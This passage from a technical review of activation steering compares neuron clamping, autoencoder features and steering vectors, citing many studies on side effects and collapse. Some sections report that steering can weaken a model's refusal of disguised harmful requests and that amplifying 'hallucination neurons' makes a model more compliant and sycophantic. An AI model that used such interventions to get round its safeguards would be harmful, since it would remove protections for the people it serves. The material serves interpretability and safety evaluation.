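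To help test whether a habit of this kind is at work, one could sort the questions by whether verse order and decimal order agree, as they do for 9.3 and 9.7, or disagree, as they do for 9.8 and 9.11. If the neurons impose verse order, zeroing them should improve answers where the orders disagree and have no effect, or do slight harm, where they agree. An equal improvement on both kinds of question would suggest some other form of interference. Separating the effect of Bible verses from that of dates and version numbers would require zeroing neurons that respond to only one of them.

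The experiment is good evidence that selecting neurons by description can find ones that matter. It provides much less evidence about safety, because Transluce reported no tests of fluency or unrelated tasks. The random sets are a weak control for general damage because the unsteered model already scored close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. A model that had lost all ability to compare numbers would have scored only about five points lower.

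### How the total push grows with the number of neurons

Monitor's default sets of 500 and 50 neurons make up only 0.11 percent and 0.011 percent of the model's 458,752 MLP neurons. How far a set moves the residual stream depends on how its neurons' effects combine, so the share doesn't determine it.

Suppose k neurons each push the stream by a length p, and the average cosine between their directions is ρ. The total push has length

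L = p · √(k + k(k − 1)ρ).

As with miLLM's summed features, the total push from k neurons grows as √k if their output vectors are unrelated (ρ = 0) and as k if they all point the same way (ρ = 1). The table gives this total in multiples of a single neuron's push.

| Neurons | Unrelated directions | Average cosine of 0.1 | Same direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 10 |
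| 50 | 7.1 | 17 | 50 |
| 500 | 22 | 160 | 500 |

In a large set of neurons, even slight agreement between their output directions is the main factor in the length of the combined push. At an average cosine of 0.1, any two neurons look almost unrelated, yet going from 50 to 500 neurons makes the push more than nine times as long. A concept search is likely to return neurons with some agreement, although descriptions based on a neuron's inputs are only a rough guide to its output direction.

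The formula also shows why a tool should use fewer neurons for strengthening than for zeroing. For illustration, suppose each neuron has an output vector of length 1, the same extreme activation q, and an activation of 0.02q on a typical token. Zeroing a neuron then changes its activation by 0.02q, while strengthening it to half the extreme changes it by 0.48q.

| Setting | Unrelated directions | Same direction |
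| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero 500 neurons | 0.45q | 10q |
| Strengthen 50 neurons to 0.5q | 3.4q | 24q |
| Strengthen 500 neurons to 0.5q | 10.7q | 240q |

By default, Monitor strengthens 50 neurons or zeroes 500, but strengthening still produces the longer push. Strengthening all 500 would produce a push 24 times as long as zeroing them.

In a real model the neurons sit in different layers, and the blocks in between respond to each push, so the effects no longer simply add up. In an informal experiment on Gemma-2-2B, an experimenter copied the activations of selected neurons from a prompt about San Francisco into one about Dallas, to change the predicted state capital from Austin to Sacramento. The sum of the neurons' estimated effects predicted the actual effect well for small sets but overestimated it for large ones. The experimenter had ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on this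 answer, and in late layers as few as five were enough to change it. The number of neurons a user needs therefore depends heavily on how the tool chooses them.

### What happens as more neurons go to zero

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, measured perplexity on Wikipedia text while they silenced more and more units. Since the text is fixed, repetitive loops can't lower the score, as they can when the model's own output is the test. In one set of experiments they set the term u to zero, which makes the whole activation SiLU(g)·u zero, so the effect is the same as zeroing the neuron. They chose neurons at random, in 100 draws for each set size, or took the "most important" ones. By importance they mean how much a unit's value changes when they add random noise to the input. (The results for important units also cover the term g, and zeroing that silences the neuron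 too.)

| Model | Unchanged | 100 random | 1,000 random | 10 important | 100 important | 1,000 important |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 18.2 | 18.4 | 20.5 | 40.3 | 40.1 | 43.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 17.9 | 18.3 | 113 | 73.6 | 77.6 | 307 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.5 | 13.8 | 24.7 | 16.5 | 16.5 | 498 |

Monitor's 500 neurons are the same share of all neurons as about 140 in the 1B model and 250 in the 3B model. Clamping a random set of that size would probably do little harm, which is consistent with Transluce's results for random sets.

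However, a particular set of neurons can do far more damage than the average. In the 1B model, the standard deviation of perplexity across draws of 1,000 random neurons was 191, larger than the mean of 113. Perplexity can't fall far below its normal value, so a spread that wide means a minority of draws did enormous damage while most did far less. The damage was also uneven among important neurons. Silencing ten of them, less than 0.01 percent of the 1B model's neurons, quadrupled perplexity, and silencing the next 90 added almost nothing. The choice of neurons can therefore matter more than their number, and searching by description doesn't screen out the dangerous ones.

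Qin and colleagues also found small sets of units that destroy a model's performance when silenced together. In 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, silencing between 3 and 45 units was enough to raise perplexity at least tenfold, and often by several orders of magnitude. In Llama-3.2-1B, silencing four units raised perplexity to 1.6 million, but silencing any one of them left it between 18.1 and 18.5, and silencing any three left it below 25. Most of these units are in the last step of the MLP block, which writes to the residual stream. They are probably single coordinates of the block's combined output, which a tool like Monitor doesn't clamp, so the numbers don't carry over to the sets of neurons it clamps. But the results are still a warning that testing neurons one at a time can miss what happens when a user changes them together.

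Zeroing is not always the gentle option. Qin and colleagues multiplied the seven critical units of Llama-3.3-70B by different factors.

| Factor | Perplexity |
| --- | --- |
| 1 (unchanged) | 5.54 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 |
| 0 | 3.9 million |
| −1 | 25.8 |
| 5 | 1,296 |

Zeroing the units did by far the most damage. Reversing their sign did comparatively little, even though it changes each unit by twice as much. The model seems to rely more on these units being large than on their sign. Zeroing is mild only when a unit's activation is small, and a unit that the model depends on at every token has a large one.

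Because damage can arrive suddenly, it helps to look at the change from one set size to the next. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, tracks the jump in log-perplexity at each step. It also distinguishes malformed text from fluent descriptions of things that aren't in the picture, which a user could easily miss.

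These experiments all concern zeroing. There is much less evidence on how many neurons a user can clamp upwards. The exception is a language-steering benchmark that used neuron sets of 1 and 5 percent, which is covered in the comparison with steering vectors.

### One, two and eight features

The Eiffel Tower experimenters varied the number of units they strengthened, though these were autoencoder features rather than neurons. They expected several features to work better than one, because the concept might be split across features that each cover slightly different contexts, and because turning on one feature without the others that are usually active with it might produce an unnatural state.

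They found 19 features about the tower across seven layers and kept the eight in layers 11, 15, 19 and 23, because they expected middle layers to hold more abstract concepts. Each feature needed its own strength. Trying every combination would have taken too long, so they used Bayesian optimization, which uses the results so far to choose the next setting to try. They ran it for two features, in layers 15 and 19, and then for all eight.

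Both sets were only marginally better than one feature. Fluency and instruction following improved a little, and the tower appeared slightly less often. The gain seems to have come partly from steering less strongly towards the concept, which can raise the harmonic mean if the other two ratings improve enough.

The search may have missed better settings because each trial scored a single reply to a single prompt, a very noisy signal for choosing eight strengths at once. The features may also have been redundant. Those in layers 15 and 19 shared several top example texts, so strengthening one may already have produced most of the effect of strengthening the other. That would agree with Goodfire's observation that one echo feature is usually enough to induce a behavior. The result is evidence against fixing a weak or incoherent output by adding more features for the same concept, but it comes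 from only one concept in one model.

### Do the 500 and 50 defaults follow from this?

Because of redundancy, a user often has to silence several neurons to remove a concept, which is another reason to use a larger set for deactivation than for strengthening. There is less evidence for the exact size of 500. Transluce showed that 500 well-chosen neurons can correct one kind of error, but its published comparison varies the concept rather than the size of the set, so it doesn't show whether 100 neurons would have worked as well with less risk, or whether 2,000 would have worked better. Qin and colleagues' random draws suggest that general damage is unlikely at this size, but a particular set could still cause it, since a few important neurons are enough.

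The default of 50 for strengthening has much weaker support. Transluce published no test of it, and the arguments for using fewer neurons don't lead to 50 in particular. In the worked example, pushing the stream as far as zeroing 500 neurons does would take about one strengthened neuron if the directions are unrelated and 21 if they are identical. The two pushes don't have to match, because strengthening has to move the model far enough for the user to notice. Still, the Gemma experiment and Goodfire's observation both suggest that a handful of well-chosen units can be enough. A user who wants to strengthen a concept has good reason to start with five or ten neurons and add more only if nothing happens.

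## Effects on behavior the user did not mean to change

A user who zeroed Llama's Bible-verse neurons to keep scripture out of its replies would also change how the model compares numbers, and would probably never notice. Off-target effects like this have at least four causes, which can act together but call for different remedies.

### Four causes

Polysemantic neurons are the most direct cause, because clamping one affects every concept it helps represent. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that each concept tends to occupy its own band of a neuron's activation values. Compared with always silencing the neuron, intervening only when its activation was in the target concept's band reduced interference with other concepts by up to 25 percentage points, and by 14 on Llama.

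A wrong or partial label can make an effect look like a side effect when it is simply what the unit does.

Related concepts may also share neurons or directions. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) describes steering with sets of 4 to 32 neurons spread across the layers. Concepts whose sets shared many neurons also tended to be related in meaning. The off-target effects of clamping such a set are therefore likely to fall mainly on related concepts, although a polysemantic neuron can link unrelated ones.

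The last cause is general disturbance. A large push in any direction outweighs the rest of the residual stream, so it can damage abilities unrelated to the concept.

### Tests that tell them apart

Each cause predicts a different result when the user changes one part of the experiment.

| Cause | Change to make | Expected result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General disturbance | Push equally far in random directions | The side effect remains |
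| Polysemantic neurons | Use other neurons for the same concept | The side effect disappears or changes |
| Related concepts | Ask for the concept in the prompt instead | The side effect remains |
| Wrong or partial label | Measure the behavior named in the label | The intended effect is weak, missing or reversed |

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares 109 steering settings with three random controls: vectors of the same length, vectors built from the same examples with shuffled labels, and vectors that disturb the output on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The real vectors moved the intended behavior by 0.124 on average, while all three controls left it almost unchanged. General disturbance therefore doesn't explain the intended effect. To find out whether it explains a side effect, one would have to measure the side effect under the same controls. The third control would be a poor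 choice for this, because it holds constant the disturbance in question.

A single random direction is not an adequate control. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports that steering the model OLMo along one random direction lowered its rate of "social" story events by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two strengths, though the intended direction had much larger effects. A user who relied on that one control might have mistaken an effect specific to that direction for the general disturbance caused by steering. Averaging over many random directions avoids this.

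A side effect can only show up on prompts where the behavior has a chance to occur. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) therefore measures 67 behaviors on six sets of prompts, ranging from ambiguous requests to borderline harmful ones. A user who tries one prompt in a chat window covers very little of that range.

### Anthropic's bias and politics features

When Anthropic steered 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet, it also measured social bias with BBQ, a set of questions that tests whether a model relies on stereotypes. Moving a feature labeled "Gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10 percent and the age bias score by 13 percent. The model kept its general knowledge throughout this range.

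The feature's label was a poor guide to its effects. Many users would expect more awareness of gender bias to reduce that bias, and they wouldn't expect it to affect age bias at all. Anthropic points out that its labels describe the topic of the texts where a feature is active, not whether the feature makes the model more or less biased. It also notes that this feature isn't necessarily active in contexts about age. Steering can still affect age bias, because Anthropic added the feature's direction to the residual stream whether or not the feature was active.

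Anthropic also counted how often the model chose anti-abortion and anti-immigration answers to opinion questions. The table gives the change in percentage points as each feature went from −5 to 5.

| Feature | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | +50 | +21.6 |
| Left-wing political ideologies | −47 | −25 |
| Political neutrality and independence | +18 | +24 |
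| The immigration feature | Not stated | 3.9, direction not stated |

The anti-abortion feature had more than five times the effect of the immigration feature on answers about immigration. General disturbance probably doesn't explain this, because it would tend to push answers towards guessing no matter which feature was steered. Instead, the anti-abortion and left-wing features had opposite effects on both kinds of answer, as expected if each carried part of a broader political outlook. The immigration feature may have had a small effect because it tracks the topic more than any opinion about it.

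Anthropic also found, in preliminary experiments on these two topics, that prompts had off-target effects comparable to those of feature steering. It calls this evidence limited. If asking a model to oppose abortion also changes its answers on immigration, the model already links the two topics, and a more precise clamp wouldn't remove that link.

Whether an effect is off-target depends on what the user wanted. For example, the neutrality feature raised anti-abortion answers from 32 to 50 percent. A user who watched only that number would see a shift to the right, but 50 percent is an even balance, which matches the feature's label.

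Some side effects are beneficial. Steering with a feature for "Multiple perspectives and balance" lowered the age bias score by 17 percent and the disability bias score by 7 percent without reducing accuracy on BBQ.

The smaller figures may be overstated. Anthropic estimated each answer rate from ten samples per question, and 29 features with 11 types of bias give 319 combinations. The most surprising result out of so many will usually look larger than it would in a repeat. This is more of a concern for the 13 percent rise in age bias than for shifts of 50 points.

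### Auto Steer and the cost of a style

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested Goodfire's Auto Steer with 14 requested styles, including funny, concise, empathetic and misleading. Auto Steer chose its settings by generating examples with and without the requested behavior, looking for features that distinguished them, and optimizing the activation values for those features. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B answered 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject, and explained their reasoning before answering. GPT-4o-mini rated the responses from 1 to 5 for coherence and for how well they showed the style.

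| Model and method | Style | Coherence | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B, no style requested | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64% |
| 8B, style requested in the prompt | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66% |
| 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46% |
| 8B, prompt and Auto Steer | 3.86 | 2.52 | 53% |
| 70B, no style requested | 3.09 | 4.94 | 86% |
| 70B, style requested in the prompt | 3.11 | 4.94 | 87% |
| 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73% |
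| 70B, prompt and Auto Steer | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79% |

Auto Steer produced more of the requested style than prompting did, but compared with prompting it lowered the 8B model's accuracy by 20 percentage points and its coherence score by more than half. It lowered the 70B model's accuracy by 13.5 points and its coherence score by about a fifth. Steering may degrade larger models less, as Braun and colleagues found with added vectors. But Sprejer and colleagues tested only Auto Steer's default strength, and they point out that different default strengths could also explain the gap between the two models.

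Some of the lost accuracy reflects missing answer tags rather than lost knowledge. Sprejer and colleagues counted a response as wrong if it lacked the required tag, even if the right answer was somewhere in the text. With the "educational" style, the 8B model scored 24.7 percent, about what random guessing would give. They report that responses with missing tags also tended to be incoherent, so the missing tags are a real failure, but of writing as much as of knowledge. Across individual responses, coherence and accuracy correlated at only about 0.3.

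### Did the styles or the steering cause the loss?

Sprejer and colleagues attribute the model's lower accuracy on exam questions to steering rather than to the jokes or sympathy in its answers, partly because prompting the model to use the same styles did not lower accuracy.

This comparison can't show that the style is harmless, because prompting hardly changed the style. It raised the style score by 0.20 on the 8B model and by 0.02 on the 70B model.

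The combination of prompting and Auto Steer gives better evidence that the steering, rather than the style, caused the loss in accuracy. On the 8B model, the combination produced more of the requested style than Auto Steer alone, and its accuracy was higher. If the style had caused the loss, accuracy should have been lower. The "educational" result also suggests that steering was the cause. A clear explanation for learners suits an exam question, yet accuracy on the 8B model fell further with this style than with humor, where it was 32.2 percent.

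Other results fit either explanation. The 8B model's score stayed at about 61 percent with the concise, diplomatic and persuasive styles, but fell much further with the humorous and emotional ones. Humor and emotion are far from the style of a normal exam answer, so they may interfere with the model's answers. They are also almost absent from its unsteered replies, so Auto Steer may have had to steer more strongly to produce them.

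Steering probably caused most of the loss, but measuring how much of it comes from style would require comparing prompting and steering at equal style scores. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) comes closer to this by testing each adjustable method at a range of strengths. On the two models it covers, no activation steering method achieved more of the target behavior than prompting without causing greater side effects overall.

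### A refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024) clamped a feature upwards to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse unsafe requests more reliably. They trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on the residual stream after the sixth layer, and found several refusal features by checking which were active while the model refused a single handwritten request.

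Clamping the refusal feature made the model refuse dangerous requests more often, as intended, but it also made the model refuse safe requests more often. The safe test prompts include questions like "How can I kill a Python process?", which share only a word with dangerous requests. The model refuses these because the clamp holds the refusal feature high whether or not the request is dangerous.

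The loss of general ability is harder to explain. Scores fell on MMLU, TruthfulQA (which tests common misconceptions) and GSM8K (school math problems). O'Brien and colleagues looked for refusals among the benchmark answers and found none. Accuracy fell in every main category of MMLU, including harmless subjects such as math, and the steered model picked option C far more often than any other. A preference for one letter regardless of the question looks like general disturbance.

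To check whether refusal itself caused the losses, the researchers also steered an unrelated feature for Western philosophy. The first version of the paper reported similar losses from this feature, and the revised version reports that it can reduce accuracy even more than the refusal feature. In one answer, the steered model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

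This is good evidence that the losses aren't specific to steering for safety, but it doesn't establish that every feature would cause them. O'Brien and colleagues found both features in refusals to the same kind of request. Also, a model that brings up philosophy in a math problem may go wrong because of the topic as well as the steering itself. Steering with random directions of the same length would separate those two causes.

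A second model gave similar results. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after O'Brien and colleagues clamped a refusal feature to 2.5.

| Measure | Unsteered | Clamped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe prompts refused (WildGuard) | 59.81% | 79.97% |
| Safe prompts refused (WildGuard) | 3.07% | 11.85% |
| MMLU accuracy | 67.95% | 59.09% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 68.71% | 64.59% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 78.85% | 60.65% |

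The GSM8K figure may be a copying error, because the paper gives the same number, 60.65 percent, for the share of safe prompts refused on another test. The drop of nearly nine points on MMLU doesn't depend on that figure. O'Brien and colleagues also describe the steered Phi-3 Mini as coherent overall, so a user reading its replies might not suspect that its abilities had declined.

### Three kinds of specificity

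Steering is specific if it changes only what the user wanted to change. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, divide specificity into three kinds:

- general specificity: the model keeps its fluency and its unrelated abilities
- control specificity: closely related behavior that should stay the same does stay the same
- robust specificity: that related behavior also survives unusual prompts, including ones written to get around it

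Suppose a user turns down a model's formality. The change has general specificity if the model can still do arithmetic, control specificity if it stays polite, and robust specificity if it stays polite even when someone insults it.

Goyal and Daumé applied the framework to vectors meant to stop models from refusing harmless requests that sound alarming. They tested five methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the results of adding a difference-of-means vector to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. All values range from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

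| Measure | Purpose | Unsteered | Steered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers harmless but alarming requests | Target | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| MMLU accuracy | General | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Safety on plainly harmful requests | Control | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Safety on disguised harmful requests | Robust | 0.55 | 0.27 |

General and control specificity mostly held across the models. The clearest exception was a vector trained directly on example replies, which lowered the MMLU score of Qwen-2.5-7B from 0.62 to 0.33. Goyal and Daumé found that the smaller losses in general ability, such as the seven points in the table, weren't statistically significant. With 500 questions per test, a real loss of a few points could easily go undetected.

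Robust specificity fell with every method on all four models, even though Goyal and Daumé had built the vectors to preserve refusal of harmful requests. They think the model represents disguised harmful requests along much the same directions as harmless ones, so steering it towards answering harmless requests also affects how it handles the disguised ones. Their evidence is a plot that reduces thousands of dimensions to two, which makes the explanation plausible but can't confirm it.

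Users of an interactive tool can miss side effects that appear only on prompts they haven't tried. If tested with an ordinary harmful request, the steered Llama model would have seemed almost as safe as before.

### Which behaviors change together

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, measured side effects on a larger set of behaviors. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to change harmfulness, hallucination or bias, using five methods, and then tested everything else in a collection of 17 datasets. They call the unintended change entanglement:

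E = √( (1/n) · Σ (steered score − unsteered score)² ),

where the sum runs over the n datasets outside the target. If four scores change by +6, −8, 0 and 0 points, E is √(100/4) = 5, although the average change is only −0.5. Squaring prevents gains and losses from canceling. It also means that improvements count as entanglement, and that random variation in the scores raises E on average, even when steering has no real effect.

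Social behaviors and normative judgment changed most, whichever behavior Siu and colleagues steered. The social behaviors are flattery, favoring certain brands, claiming human traits and trying to keep the user talking. Normative judgment covers everyday morality and political views. Entanglement for the most affected category exceeded 10 percent in Llama and was around 5 percent in the other two models. Entanglement for reasoning stayed below 2 percent, which may be little more than noise.

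The direction of a side effect was hard to predict. Steering against hallucinations moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. In Qwen, reducing one form of bias could worsen another. Two methods tested on Llama were both aimed at reducing claims the model had no basis for, but one also made Llama contradict the supplied text less often, while the other made it do so more often. At least part of this side effect therefore comes from the particular vector rather than from a fixed link between the two behaviors.

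The stable reasoning scores seem to conflict with the heavy losses under Auto Steer and in Phi-3 Mini. One likely reason is that Siu and colleagues' standard setup filtered out vectors that changed the model's output too much on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, entanglement rose sharply in most cases and often more than doubled. The filter removes the settings most likely to cause general disturbance, so the remaining effects should mostly be on related behavior. GPQA, one of the two reasoning tests, is also so hard that models of this size score only slightly above guessing, so their scores have little room to fall.

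If this is right, a user who steers at moderate strengths and tests only the model's knowledge could conclude that steering had no side effects, even though the model's answers had become more flattering or shifted politically.

Broad tests can also miss damage. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) steered models towards one task at a time, then tested them on all eleven of their tasks. Scores for general instruction following barely declined, while scores on some narrower tasks fell much more. The researchers used 50 prompts per task, so a single score can easily be off by several points. When they steered towards step-by-step math, directions learned from examples reduced performance on other tasks less than random directions did. For the other two targets, the result varied by model. This suggests that general disturbance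 causes a good part of the damage in some cases.

An overall score can improve even when steering mostly affects unrelated outputs. According to *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, steering against social stereotypes suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned models. The aggregate measures did not show this difference. The fine-tuned result is more relevant to interactive tools, where most models are fine-tuned for chat.

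### What "hallucination neurons" do

Reports that a few neurons control hallucination began with *H-Neurons*, by Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025). They asked models trivia questions ten times each and kept 1,000 questions with ten correct answers and 1,000 with ten wrong ones. For each neuron, they measured the length of its contribution relative to the block's whole output. They then trained a classifier limited to a few neurons to tell false answers from true ones, and it used less than 0.1 percent of the model's neurons. On new trivia questions, the classifier for Llama-3.1-8B was right 70.1 percent of the time, compared with 56.1 percent for one that used random neurons.

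Next, Gao and colleagues multiplied these neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, the six models generally became more willing to accept false premises, follow misleading text and give up a correct answer when a user objected. Amplifying the neurons also weakened safeguards against harmful requests. The trend wasn't perfectly steady; in Gemma-3-4B, for example, agreement with mistaken users rose and then fell.

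Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons carry a general tendency to comply, and that inventing an answer is one form of it. A user who saw the label "hallucination" and turned these neurons up or down would therefore change how readily the model gives in to people. The label is partial at best because it describes when the neurons are active but little of what they do.

A neuron's label may not even describe the main effect of clamping it. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reports that zeroing hallucination neurons in three models changed the hallucination rate by only 0.2 percentage points, which is consistent with no effect. It treats the neurons as markers of hallucination rather than a means of controlling it.

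Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, silenced nine hallucination neurons in Gemma 3 4B. Accuracy on trivia questions fell from 49.6 to 47.2 percent, although removing a cause of hallucination should have raised it. Silencing random neurons from the same layers lowered accuracy to 48.2 percent, so more than half of the drop may come from disturbing any nine neurons in those layers.

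They also found that the selected neurons had close substitutes. Of 22 neurons chosen on three sets of questions, 19 correlated above 0.7 with neurons outside the selection, and repeating the selection on resampled data gave sets that overlapped only moderately. So a tool that offered "the hallucination neurons" would be offering one of several possible sets, and another set might have different side effects.

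Nguyen's replication, *We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons*, supports the link to compliance. Amplifying 38 neurons in Gemma 3 4B made the model follow misleading text 6.3 percentage points more often, while amplifying random neurons had no such effect. At high strengths, the model stopped answering with a letter and wrote out its choice in words. The scoring program counted these replies as refusals to follow the misleading text, so the model seemed to resist it until Nguyen read the replies.

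## Clamping neurons compared with adding steering vectors

Clamped neurons, clamped features and added vectors have all produced off-target effects. These methods differ in two ways that comparisons often merge. They either set a value, which overrides what the model computed, or add to it, and they change either neurons, autoencoder features or a whole direction in the residual stream. Researchers have tried every combination. For example, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, clamped a direction that they had built from contrasting prompts.

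| What to change | Set a value | Add to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons | Monitor | Neuron Persona Library |
| Features | Templeton and colleagues | miLLM |
| Directions | Lekeas and Stamatopoulos | Ramp's Steer |

Switching from Monitor to Steer changes both what the user steers and how the tool steers it. If the text is then more coherent, the switch alone doesn't show whether the earlier problems came from using neurons or from clamping them.

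### How researchers make a steering vector

Researchers usually compute the steering vector v as a difference of means. They record the residual stream while the model reads texts with the concept and texts without it, average the activations for each set, and subtract the second average from the first.

Suppose two joyful texts give the stream vectors (3, 1, 0) and (5, 1, 2), and two neutral ones give (1, 1, 1) and (1, 3, 1). The averages are (4, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 1), so v = (3, −1, 0). Many researchers then scale v to length 1, which gives about (0.95, −0.32, 0), so that the strength alone sets the size of the added vector. Each layer and token position has its own v, and *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes choosing the final one from these.

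The vector captures every difference between the two sets. If the joyful texts are also shorter, v partly represents brevity. Contrasting prompts are meant to keep everything else equal. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) wrote five prompts to elicit a behavior and five to elicit its opposite or neutral replies, and combined each with 20 questions. If both sets of prompts use the same questions, the topics largely cancel out.

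Wu and colleagues made their steering vectors from 72 responses with the concept, written by GPT-4o-mini, and 72 without it, written by the Gemma model they wanted to steer. The vectors may therefore contain some of the difference between the two models' writing styles, which could be one reason they steered poorly.

It is hard to predict whether a vector will work. Across 50 behaviors, Bas and Novak found practically no correlation (−0.05) between how far apart the two sets were and how well the vector steered. Using more examples did help, as they illustrated with a vegan persona. Vectors built from more data could be applied at higher strengths before quality collapsed.

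The same method can also produce a different steering vector when it is applied to new prompts. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos built three new vectors for the same decision from new samples. These were nearly identical to one another but almost at right angles to the original, so two vectors with the same label can be quite different interventions.

### What each approach asks of the user

Clamping neurons requires either written descriptions of the neurons to search, as in Monitor, or statistics on when each neuron is active. The user then chooses the neurons and a target value for each, unless the tool does so.

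Features can be steered only if someone has already trained an autoencoder on the right model and layer. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for steering models from one language to another, could test features at only five layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It couldn't test them in Aya-Expanse-8B, which had no public autoencoder.

Making a steering vector requires only examples and access to the model's activations, not labels or an autoencoder. Wu and colleagues put the cost of generating 144 examples at less than a cent. Choosing the layer is harder because the useful layers lie in narrow regions that vary by model, according to *How Far Can You Steer?*.

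Users can make a vector for any concept they can illustrate, whereas a search returns only units that already have a suitable description. But users have to know which concept to illustrate. For example, few people trying to fix a model's number comparisons would think to write contrasting prompts about Bible verses.

### Setting a value or adding to it

Clamping a direction, unlike clamping a neuron, fixes the stream's whole component along it. For a direction v of length 1, the rule is

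h ← h + (c − v · h)v.

The difference between clamping and adding grows as a reply starts to discuss the steered topic. Suppose the component along v starts at 0, then rises to 2 and 4 as the text includes more words about the topic.

| Component before steering | After adding 5 | After clamping to 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 |

Adding a steering vector shifts the activations by the same amount even when the concept is already strong. *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering* (2026), which studies a speech-generating model, gives this as the reason to clamp. The model continues from its own steered output, so the effects of repeated additions compound, whereas a clamp changes the activation only by the amount needed to reach the target.

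As with neurons, clamping also lowers the values at tokens that were above the target. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a compromise that moves only the tokens below a threshold.

### Opposite results in Gemma and Llama

Wu and colleagues compared adding and clamping for autoencoder features in two Gemma models, using 500 concepts per setting. For each concept, they tried 14 strengths, picked the one that performed best on five instructions and scored it on another five. Each score is the harmonic mean of the ratings for concept, instruction following and fluency, on a scale from 0 to 2.

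| Model and layer | Adding | Clamping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.177 | 0.063 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.151 | 0.061 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.191 | 0.126 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 0.140 | 0.120 |

Clamping scored lower than adding steering vectors in every setting, with a reported average of 0.088 against 0.165, although the four clamping scores in the table average 0.093. The gap was much smaller in the larger model. At layer 31, the two methods were nearly tied, with clamping winning 49.2 percent of direct comparisons.

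The gap in the 2B model is surprisingly large, because most features are off on most tokens, and there the two operations are identical. Wu and colleagues tried a clamp that can only raise a feature, and it made no significant difference, so the gap probably doesn't come from the clamp lowering features that are already above the target.

They also noticed that weak clamps raised the concept rating and lowered the instruction-following rating much as strong ones did, which a small change shouldn't do. The formula in their appendix may help explain this, because it leaves out the step that sets a feature's weak readings to zero. If their code left it out too, a feature that is off could have a negative reading, and clamping it to even a small positive value would be a large change. The formula may just be shorthand, though.

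The Eiffel Tower experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the opposite result. The experimenters clamped the same feature to the strength that had worked best for adding the steering vector. The tower appeared in more replies, and ratings for fluency and instruction following didn't fall.

The experimenters offer two explanations. Clamping may prevent excessive activations on tokens where the feature is already high, or it may counteract "suppressor" features that push the concept back down. They lean towards the second because clamping improved the concept rating but not fluency.

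The suppressor explanation works only if the experimenters fixed the stream's component along the feature's direction, which can be negative. A feature's activation f is never below zero, so clamping it to c gives a push of c − f, which is never larger than the push of c from addition. If the experimenters clamped the activation itself, the clamp couldn't have overcome resistance that addition failed to overcome, and the gain more likely came from avoiding overshoot.

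The experimenters suggest that the model or the concept may explain the disagreement with the Gemma result. Neither experiment involved neurons, and the Llama experiment tested only one feature, which can't outweigh an average over 500 concepts. Still, it shows that clamping isn't always the worse choice.

### A clamp that kept the text fluent

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had Llama-3-8B-Instruct play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player either cooperates or defects. They steered the model along one direction and measured the probability that it would choose "Cooperate" over "Defect". They also let it write eight more tokens to check whether the text stayed coherent.

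| Intervention | Strength | Probability of "Cooperate" | Text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 0.38 | Fluent |
| Adding | −5 | 0.005 | Fluent |
| Adding | +10 | 0.82 | Degraded |
| Adding | +40 | 0.95 | One token repeated |
| Clamping | −30 | 0.00 | Fluent |
| Clamping | +30 | 0.93 | Fluent |

Clamping moved the decision across almost the whole range, and Lekeas and Stamatopoulos judged the text fluent throughout. Adding a steering vector had visibly damaged the text by the time the strength reached +10, and it caused repetition at both +20 and −20.

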